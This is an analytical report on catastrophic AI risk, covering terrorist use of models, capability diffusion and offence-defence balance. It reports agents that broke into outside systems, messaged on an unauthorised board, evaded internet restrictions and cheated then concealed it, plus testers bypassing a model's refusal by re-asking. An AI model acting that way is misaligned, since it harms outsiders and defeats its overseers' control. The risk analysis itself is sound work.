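Juelich gives more detail in Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. Her interviewees described using the major commercial systems since 2023, for tasks that ranged from making bombs more lethal to learning how to jump motorcycles over defensive trenches. A former commander told her that trial and error can kill you, whereas "AI gives you accuracy". The former members also said AI played an important role in learning to weaponise drones. Juelich writes that none of this has been catastrophic, but that small gains can add up to a new capability. These are the recollections of people who have left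 the group, and we can't tell from them how many more people died because of AI. They are still evidence against the view that terrorists are too conservative to use it.

Refusals by the models do not seem to be much of an obstacle. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed. A single complete answer on a mass-casualty subject was enough for a fail. The test measured only whether models answered the requests, so it leaves open whether anybody could act on the answers.

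Forecasts based on this evidence are fairly restrained. In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI's effect on terrorism to be cumulative, not revolutionary. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) gives a somewhat more worrying forecast. It breaks the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into how often people attempt it, how often they succeed and how much damage a success does. It concludes that more non-great-power wars would probably raise the expected harm, mainly because AI capabilities would spread and AI would help with planning. It adds that the true effect could be much higher or lower than its assessment, particularly for biological attacks.

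So far, AI has made violent people somewhat better at familiar kinds of violence. Bengio's argument is about someone who creates an autonomous system and releases it, not a terrorist who uses a chatbot. The expertise this requires is less rare than the expertise needed to make a biological weapon. Anyone who can program can write a wrapper, and the engineers in Gambetta and Hertog's data would not have found it hard. If a model capable of catastrophic harm were freely available, the shortage of skill that defeated Aum would offer little protection, and safety would depend on how few people wanted to use the model for harm.

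### The Belfer pre-mortem

A pre-mortem is an exercise in which people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out how it probably happened. Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock, Juelich and colleagues (2026) conducted one for the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. They ask which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack, sketch two scenarios and end with nine falsifiable predictions.

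The computer scientist Stephen Casper explained the work in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). The work defines a major attack as one in which terrorists kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, thresholds taken from laws on frontier AI. Casper thinks it is fairly easy to predict that the first such attack will probably involve biology, chemistry or hacking, and that it will probably use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

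The second prediction covers every model except the well-guarded ones, but a single major attack through a well-guarded model would refute it. The reasoning behind it is sound. Malicious users can choose from all the models in the world, so what they can do depends on the most capable badly guarded model, whatever precautions other developers take. The single-actor argument therefore applies to the suppliers of AI as well as its users.

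Casper says that "something's eventually going to happen" and that trends suggest credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already. He is most confident about hacking, where he thinks models at the level of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol might already be enough for large attacks on infrastructure or companies. He expects an open-weight model to match them at hacking around Christmas 2026. He is less certain about biology and chemistry, because there is less open research and no major incident to learn from, though he cites an attack in India in which the plotters consulted AI models about poisons such as ricin.

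Even if all nine predictions came true, the event would be far less destructive than what Bengio has in mind. The Orlando gunman killed 49 people with ordinary firearms, so an attack can be "major" by this definition even if AI made the attacker no more destructive than a man with a rifle. The predictions are useful mainly as a test of premise 3. If highly capable models spread and no such attack follows for several years, that would suggest willing and able people are rarer than feared. If one does occur, it would confirm that such people exist, but not show how many would attempt something a million times worse.

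### People who would welcome a successor

In an interview with CNBC in late 2024, Bengio said he worried about people who "might be happy to see humanity replaced by machines". He gave no names or numbers. As Futurism reported, he called these people a fringe but said they can have a lot of power and could act on their views unless there are guardrails.

Some prominent people have publicly expressed broadly similar views. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk entitled "AI Succession" that power will inevitably pass from humanity to AI and that people should prepare for this and not fear it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he set out his reasoning in four steps: no government or other body speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can decide for everyone how the world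 is run; researchers will work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also mentions Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who has described AIs as humanity's heirs.

Sutton's argument starts from the same failure of coordination that the single-actor argument relies on. He and Bengio agree that nobody can currently stop everyone from building superintelligence. Bengio concludes that people should create institutions that can, while Sutton concludes that they should accept the result.

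Treating such views as a plan to kill people would be unfair. A person can predict that AI will replace humanity and regret the prospect, or welcome it as a slow and peaceful handover, much as parents accept that their children will outlive them. Refusing to limit AI because one thinks humans have no right to control their successors goes further, and being willing to harm people to speed up the process goes much further. Sutton argues about what will happen and how to feel about it, and he does not call for violence. There is also no public record of a developer building a system to replace humanity.

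The refusal to set limits is probably the step that matters most for premise 3. A developer who regards human control of AI as unjust has a reason to leave out the safeguards, and if the system then turned out to be dangerous, it would not help anyone that it was designed without hatred. Bengio described a milder version of this in 2023, when he wrote that many researchers are drawn to making human-like beings with emotions, a human appearance or even consciousness. He thinks developers should above all avoid giving AI a survival instinct, which evolution gave to every animal, but someone who wants to create a new form of life might have exactly that goal.

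Very few terrorists could build an advanced AI, but some of the people who look forward to an AI successor to humanity are among the world's best AI researchers or control large companies. This group is probably small, and few if any of its members want anyone to die. But they would have access to a dangerous system years before the public did, and screening staff for criminal records or extremist links would not identify them. Almost all the evidence about them is what they have said, so any estimate of how they would act is a guess.

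### Developers who make mistakes

Almost any actor with the means to build a rogue AI could do so by accident, because a mistake doesn't require a bad motive. The careless group is therefore potentially the largest of the three, and it includes the companies with the most capable systems.

Bengio warned in 2023 about AI systems that discover they can cheat to obtain their reward, the score that training teaches them to increase. He compared them to companies. Society lets companies pursue profit because this mostly leads them to provide useful things, but they also find loopholes that let them pollute legally. He wrote that if cheating became an AI's dominant goal, other goals that humans had set for it might become insignificant.

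Something of this kind happened on a modest scale in 2026, when, according to the Harvard Gazette, agents built by four leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) broke into hundreds of systems belonging to businesses and governments in Australia and the United States. The best-documented case began on 11 July, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack served mainly to find out how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers.

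Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. In September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had got around internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

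Two sceptics writing in the Breakthrough Journal think people have read too much into these events. They say they have no special expertise in AI but have spent years examining claims of technological catastrophe, and they see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition. Training had taught the models to cheat and cover it up by rewarding cheating that went undetected. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and an almost unlimited computing budget in a poorly secured test environment, with the safeguards of its commercial products switched off. The writers add that every high-profile incident has involved models under test, and they compare these tests to test flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits to see when it will fail. They find no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released products that have reasonable safeguards.

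Much of this is persuasive as an account of the causes, and it is a good reason not to describe the agents as rebels, but it is a weak objection to premise 3. A developer that rewards cheating by accident, removes the safeguards and puts the result in a leaky test environment is what the premise means by a careless actor, whether or not the agents had a will of their own. The aircraft comparison is also less comforting than the writers suggest, because test pilots fly away from towns, while these tests did damage to outsiders who had not agreed to take part.

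The sceptics have a stronger case about severity. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, and nothing in the reports suggests that the agents tried to harm people. Breaking into a company's computers is very different from endangering a large part of humanity, and there is no established way to infer how often one will happen from how often the other does. But the incidents do show that money, expertise and a public commitment to safety are not enough to keep an agent within bounds.

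They may also understate how common such errors are. OpenAI took several days to identify its own agents even after the victim had gone public, and a smaller developer with less monitoring might never have found out. Each developer also carries out a very large number of tests and training runs. If only one run in 10,000 went badly wrong, a company with 5,000 runs a year would have a 39% chance of at least one such failure each year. Having only a few companies at the frontier therefore offers less protection than it seems to.

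Some developers know about the danger and carry on, so "careless" does not quite describe them. Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus for its stock-market flotation that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity", and the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI have called for development to slow down. Both companies carry on largely because of the competitive pressure that Bengio described in 2023. A company may judge, perhaps correctly, that a rival would be worse, but people at every laboratory can believe this at once, and believing it does not make any of their systems safer.

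### When care makes no difference

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI defend the institute's view that anybody who builds a superintelligence with current methods is unsafe. Their argument does not depend on malice or ideology, and it depends very little on carelessness, because they believe that nobody currently knows how to be careful enough. Developers train modern AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, so Yudkowsky and Soares think developers cannot choose the finished system's goals. In their view, a conscientious laboratory would get a system with alien goals just as a reckless one would.

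In the formula, this makes the danger from each builder of superintelligence nearly certain, so one builder is enough even if there are few of them, and the argument no longer needs premise 2. It also changes the policy, because vetting staff, licensing developers and keeping weights away from terrorists make sense only if some builders are safe. If none are, the only remedy is for nobody to build superintelligence until people understand how to control it.

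Bengio agrees that no one has found a reliable method of alignment, but he thinks a careful developer could choose a safer design, such as the oracle with no goals of its own.

The incidents of 2026 fit both positions. Some of the best-funded laboratories failed to control systems far weaker than a superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But laboratories also investigated and disclosed their failures, and OpenAI paused training afterwards, which is how engineers usually make a technology safer. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that this works only while the failures are survivable, and that a superintelligence would not allow a second attempt. That reply depends on premise 4, because it assumes that no defence could contain such a system once it existed.

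## How a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widespread

Very few people who might want to cause a catastrophe could train an advanced AI system today, but a dangerous capability could reach them through six main channels: better algorithms, cheaper hardware, publication of a model's weights, theft of the weights, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and independent reproduction. Some channels lower the cost of training a model and others lower the cost of modifying or running one, so they don't all make the capability available to the same people.

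### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of the first two channels. A developer spends i dollars on training. Hardware turns the dollars into operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance, which is something directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts the next word:

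performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h stands for the hardware and f_a for the algorithms, and both improve over time. A given level of performance therefore costs less to reach, and more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same amount of money also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

The access effect can be very large. In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy. In 2021, it cost $5. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

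If a dangerous capability appears once performance passes a certain level, the developer with the most compute will probably reach that level first. Smaller developers reach it later through the access effect, but by then the performance effect has taken the leader further ahead. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" for much the same reason. Leaders also tend to raise their spending faster than other developers and to keep some of their algorithms secret, which widens the gap.

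If this is right, only a few large companies will have the capability at first, and governments and others can use that time to prepare. But a leader may get little warning that this period has begun, because capabilities can emerge abruptly even while measured performance rises smoothly.

The two effects affect different premises. A person who wants to kill millions needs only a system good enough to do it, so the leader's better system makes no difference to premise 2. It matters only for premise 4, if people can use it for defence.

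### How fast algorithms improve

Better algorithms mainly make training cheaper. They can also make models cheaper to run, since a smaller model may perform as well. If algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, a developer can reach the same capability a year later with a third of the operations.

The 3x figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who used data from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4x and an estimate of roughly 3x that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from the falling prices of open models.

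Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got about 6x. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale and assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k·log F + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta used the same methods at several sizes within each family. The average k was 0.168, and b at the frontier rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4x, the Llama 3.1 family gives 20x, and the full range runs from 1x (no progress) to 50x.

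The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each capability level it studied, the paper took the models that had set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute and fitted a line through them over time. From 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell by a median of 16x a year, or 60x using an average with subjective weights. The paper's forecast for the following year was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

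These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 3x figure leaves out everything developers do after pre-training, such as teaching a model to reason at length before it answers. MIRI's figure includes that work and measures how quickly followers catch up with something a leader has already done, which is what matters for the single-actor argument.

One weakness of MIRI's method is that its answer depends on how much more compute the first model used than it needed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about a hundred times as much compute as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, though it calls the Grok figure speculative. Both models date from July 2025 and scored within two points of each other on Epoch's capability index. If the estimate is even roughly right, a line drawn from Grok 4 to Qwen3-235B would show a hundredfold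 gain in efficiency in two weeks simply because xAI had used far more compute than it needed.

According to a newsletter from Epoch AI, lines fitted to a handful of models sometimes give absurd rates, such as 30,000x a year. The newsletter's best guess, which includes all stages of training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

### From 10^26 operations to 10^23

If a dangerous capability first appears in a training run of 10^26 FLOP and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed falls a thousandfold, to 10^23 FLOP, after log(1,000)/log(g) years.

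| Yearly gain | Source | Years to reach 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 6.3 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 3.9 |
| 10x | Epoch AI, best guess | 3.0 |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 2.5 |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 |

Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in training, and rents for $2 an hour. The original run would occupy 100,000 chips for about a month and cost about $140 million. The later run would occupy 100 chips for a month and cost $140,000. A few dozen organisations might be able to afford the original run, while a great many small companies and quite a few individuals could afford the later one.

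There are good reasons to think the table is too pessimistic. It assumes that an improvement helps small training runs as much as large ones, which may be false. The Epoch newsletter describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most improvements work like that, a developer with only 10^23 FLOP benefits less from them than the leaders do and has to wait longer to reach the same capability. But these experiments were tiny by modern standards, and nobody has repeated them near 10^23 FLOP.

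The newsletter also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data. A better algorithm can spread through a single published paper, but leading companies spend billions of dollars on data and have no reason to give it away. A small developer might have to get the equivalent by distillation.

A newcomer would also have to pay for more than the final training run. Developers run many experiments before they settle on a method, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that most compute spending at AI companies goes to these experiments. Someone who copies a known method can skip many of them, but not all.

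### Cheaper hardware and cheaper use

Falling hardware prices lower all three costs, but hardware improves more slowly than algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that operations per dollar grow by about 1.3x a year. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they double roughly every two years, or about 1.4x a year.

Together with a 3x gain from algorithms, this makes the dollar cost of a given capability fall about fourfold a year, or a thousandfold in five years. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites the same thousandfold figure from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. On that trend, matching the best 2024 model in 2029 would cost about as much as a family car. Kembery warns that progress might hit an unforeseen limit.

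Using AI models is also getting cheaper. Companies charge for their models by the token, a piece of text about a word long or shorter. *Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of a given level of test performance was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. This tracks the cost of use better than the price per token alone, because recent models often use many more tokens on each question.

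The most advanced models keep getting more expensive. The compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010, or quadrupled each year, according to Pilz and colleagues. Hardware gets only 1.3 to 1.4 times cheaper each year, so spending on the largest runs roughly triples. The claims that AI is becoming cheap and that only giant companies can afford it are both right, because the first is about a fixed capability and the second is about the frontier. Premise 2 is about a fixed capability, the lowest one that is enough for catastrophe.

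### Publishing the weights, or stealing them

When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it. Modifying it also becomes cheap, and the only large cost left is the hardware to run it. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall the copies.

The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which fine-tuning can often undo. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests how well models carry out cyberattacks, reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task. The testers got around this without fine-tuning, by asking again a few times.

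Theft removes the same costs, but only for the thief. A government that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so the number of actors might rise by just one. But theft is worse than publication in two ways. A thief can take a model before its developer has decided it is safe to release, or one the developer thinks is too dangerous to publish. A thief who can break into a leading AI company is also more likely than the average downloader to have the chips to run many copies.

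### Distillation and independent reproduction

An actor who can't get a strong model's weights can still use distillation, which means training a weaker model on a large amount of text the strong model produces. This makes training cheaper, and if the new model is smaller, it is also cheaper to run. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

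*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can use such methods to keep up. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of skills severalfold, and for a narrow skill by more, but probably not by the full factor of ten. Distillation doesn't take much text. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with around 4 billion tokens, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and a third company, Moonshot, of distilling Claude.

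Distilled models retain less of the original's ability as they get smaller. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests but worse on everything else. Distillation also depends on leading companies giving others access to their strongest models.

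Independent reproduction also lowers the research part of the training cost. Once a leader has shown that something is possible, others know it is worth attempting, and public hints and researchers who change jobs help them do it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies had their own within months. Epoch estimates that one of these, R1, took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

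Both channels still require people who know how to train large models, and that knowledge spreads slowly because much of it comes from experience. The companies that followed o1 were already building language models. A terrorist group with the same public information and a rented data centre would have to start without that experience.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The time an open-weight model takes to match the best closed model is the most direct measure of how fast the means spread. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, up from the three months it reported in October 2025. The lag was equivalent to 8 points on its index, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

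AISI found that the best open-weight model it tested lagged closed models by four to seven months in cyberattacks. The Chinese company Z.ai released that model, GLM-5.2, in June 2026. It did about as well on short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI's earlier tests, on open-weight models from January to September 2025, had shown a lag of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, as of October 2026.

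The gap between open and closed models is growing slightly on Epoch's general index and shrinking on AISI's hacking tests, but neither change is large enough to establish a trend. Over a longer period the gap has narrowed. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models took over a year to match GPT-4, whereas R1 came only four months after the first preview of o1, though R1 didn't fully catch up.

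A model four months behind the leaders can be much less capable if the leaders have just made a jump. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model of the day scored 60. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, shows a starker difference. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but when given 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, it never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The most capable closed models managed it for about 20 of the 41.

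The lag is also shorter than better algorithms alone would predict. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute should take about 25 months to catch up if algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, 15 months at 6x, and 7 months even at 60x. Distillation and copying probably explain some of the difference. Some of the difference may not be real, either because followers train their models to do well on the tests or because leaders use more compute than they need.

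The lag depends most on whether a few companies keep publishing their models' weights. According to Epoch, Meta championed open weights and then backed away from them, Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same, and Baidu moved toward them after DeepSeek's success. A few such decisions could greatly lengthen the lag or eliminate it. Whether companies should publish weights is a separate question that depends on the benefits as well as the risks.

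### Which kinds of availability exist today

Anyone can use a capable model, and anyone with moderate technical skill can modify one that is a few months behind the frontier. Running a single copy is harder than downloading it. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, which at one byte each take up 235 gigabytes of memory, about ten times what a high-end gaming card holds. Most home computers can't run it, but a rented server or a small company can. In August 2025, Epoch found that smaller models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier models from at most a year earlier.

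One skilled person with a few thousand dollars can already do real damage with an AI model. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for Firefox security flaws into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

Running very many copies takes much more money. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's simulated network attacks, with a budget of 100 million tokens, cost about $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hundred thousand such attacks would cost $4.6 million on the first model and $119,000 on the second. A government or a rich criminal group could afford either amount, and an individual might be able to afford the smaller one. But somebody has to supply the chips, and a company renting out that many has a chance to notice what its customer is doing. Whether governments can use that chance is a question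 about control of computing power.

Only a few organisations can currently train a model near the frontier. Epoch estimates that even the efficient Chinese open-weight models of 2025 took 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. On the assumptions above, a final training run of that size costs $5 million to $9 million, excluding experiments and salaries.

Premise 2 is therefore true today of using and modifying models, partly true of running them at scale, and false of training them. No model people can now download is known to be capable of what Bengio fears, so the premise is a forecast about a later model. If a company built such a model tomorrow and others kept publishing at the present rate, an open-weight equivalent would follow in roughly four to seven months. Ordinary people could run one at home after perhaps another year, and a small company could train its own within two to six years.

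## Whether defences could stop one rogue AI

Bengio gives less argument for premise 4, that the defences fail, than for the other three premises. In the N-actor formula, s is the chance that the defences fail, and if s is small enough, a world with many reckless developers can still be fairly safe.

### "My good AI against your bad AI"

By the time a small group can build a rogue AI, large companies and governments will probably have had similar systems for months. Because of the performance effect, they will also have better ones, and many more chips to run them on. The rogue AI will face banks, power companies and armies whose own AI is at least as capable, and it will have to beat all of them.

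Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, made this objection in a January 2024 interview with TIME. He wanted to open the technology up as widely as possible, so that progress would be fast and the bad guys would always trail behind. After that, he said, "it's my good AI against your bad AI". When asked about a human who gives an AI the urge to dominate, LeCun said that smarter, good AIs would take it down, and compared them to police and armies. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that plenty of Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly.

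LeCun is right that the police can usually defeat an armed individual without disarming everybody else first, but they tend to arrive after the shooting has started. A country survives this because one gunman can kill only a limited number of people, so the comparison is a much better guide to who wins in the end than to how many people die first.

A lead also helps only if it is long enough. Suppose, on an imaginary scale, that an AI needs a capability of 200 to cause a catastrophe and defenders need 300 to prevent one. If capability rises by 10 points a month and reckless developers trail the leaders by five months, they reach 200 when the leaders are at 250. The world is then exposed for five months, even though the good AIs are ahead the whole time. If prevention takes only 220, LeCun is right and there is no dangerous period. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the answer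 probably differs between kinds of attack.

### When good owners don't have good AIs

In his 2024 post, Bengio points out that an AI may behave badly even if its owner means well. He is replying to the claim that good AIs would win because there are more good people than bad. If developers cannot reliably control what their systems pursue, the number of good owners is a poor guide to the number of good AIs. Some AIs meant to defend against a rogue AI might even help it.

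LeCun rejects this argument. He told TIME that people set an AI's goals, that it would be stupid to build in a wish to dominate, and that nobody would buy such a system. The incidents of 2026 count against his first claim, since OpenAI did not set out to attack Hugging Face, but they don't show that AIs want to dominate anyone.

A well-behaved AI might also be unable to act against a rogue one. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post, points out that the people who control a defensive AI have to obey the law and are liable for what it does. A rogue AI can break into computers all over the world, while a company that sent its own AI to delete the rogue AI's copies would be committing crimes in every country where it did so. Governments can give themselves emergency powers, but many of them would have to do so quickly and at the same time.

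Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, adds that people may not trust a good AI enough to give it the authority and resources it needs. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or more resilient societies would solve the problem. The options he thinks might work are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building human-level AI, or giving control to friendly AIs that humans can no longer correct.

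Bengio also stresses that a rogue AI could choose the method that most favours the attacker, and that a lethal first strike might decide the outcome before the defenders' greater numbers mattered. His main example is a biological weapon, which an AI could develop in secret and release all at once. Human armies rarely use such weapons, partly because a pathogen can spread back to the side that released it and mutate until that side's vaccine no longer works. An AI wouldn't face this risk because it can't catch a disease.

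A rogue AI would still need electricity, and for now people run the power stations. Bengio links the incentive to get rid of humanity to a time when AI can control robots that do the physical work. Until then, a rogue AI that wanted to survive would have a strong reason to keep people alive, though not necessarily free. An AI would have no such reason if it were carrying out the instructions of someone who wanted everybody dead and the AI destroyed too.

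### Hacking

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to cause a harm compared with how hard it is to prevent or contain it. In computer security, defenders have some advantages. A software company can run the best available model on its own code before anyone else sees that code, and each fix protects every user who installs it.

The weak point in defence is getting fixes installed. Hospitals and factories often run old software for years, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. That is how GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says in *That Mythos moment* that defenders must patch everything, while attackers need only one success. That is true of getting in, but a serious attack on a company takes dozens of further steps, any of which can give the intruder away.

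AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones to measure those further steps. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version finished in six of ten and became the first to clear both of AISI's simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI expects that a larger token budget would have improved the results.

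The simulation had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has access to them, but does not settle how well it would do against well-defended ones.

If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time and the attacker can try ten times, the chance of at least one success is 97%. If defenders notice half of the failed attempts and then shut the attacker out for good, the chance falls to 46%. The range results don't show which figure is closer to real life, because nobody was watching the network.

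Today's defences are meant for attacks that use a single, carefully written piece of code, as Bengio pointed out in 2023, but a rogue AI might launch a huge variety of attacks at once. A test with one attacker and one network cannot address this worry. Defenders could use AI to respond just as quickly, at least where they have installed it.

Hacking alone seems unlikely to kill a large part of humanity. An attack that shut down power and water across a whole continent for months might, but engineers can usually repair or replace damaged systems sooner than that. Hacking is probably more useful to a rogue AI as a way to get money, chips and laboratory equipment.

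### Biology

The balance looks worse for defenders in biology, because a pathogen copies itself. If infections double every five days and nothing slows them, one case becomes about a million in 100 days. The first Covid-19 vaccine to complete large trials was approved almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut that time to 100 days, which would still be long enough for one case to become about a million at that rate.

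But someone has to make the pathogen first. The history of Aum Shinrikyo suggests that the difficulty of the physical steps has protected people better than secrecy has. The best evidence on whether AI removes this obstacle is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

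The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. More AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though this difference just missed statistical significance, and they finished that task about six days earlier. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

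So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a tenfold improvement from mid-2025 models, but it can't rule out a twofold one.

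Computer-based tests have produced very different results. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biosecurity tasks that needed no laboratory. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores on a test of 322 virology troubleshooting questions. Experts, who each answered a portion of the questions, averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models on their own scored 55% to 61%. The novices evidently did not get all the help the models could have given them.

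One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only through hands-on work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, suggest that it explains only part of the gap. They and a fourth co-author, from the nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Of the 60 AI users who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as requesting the right pieces of DNA. The notebooks showed that only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and four of those used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

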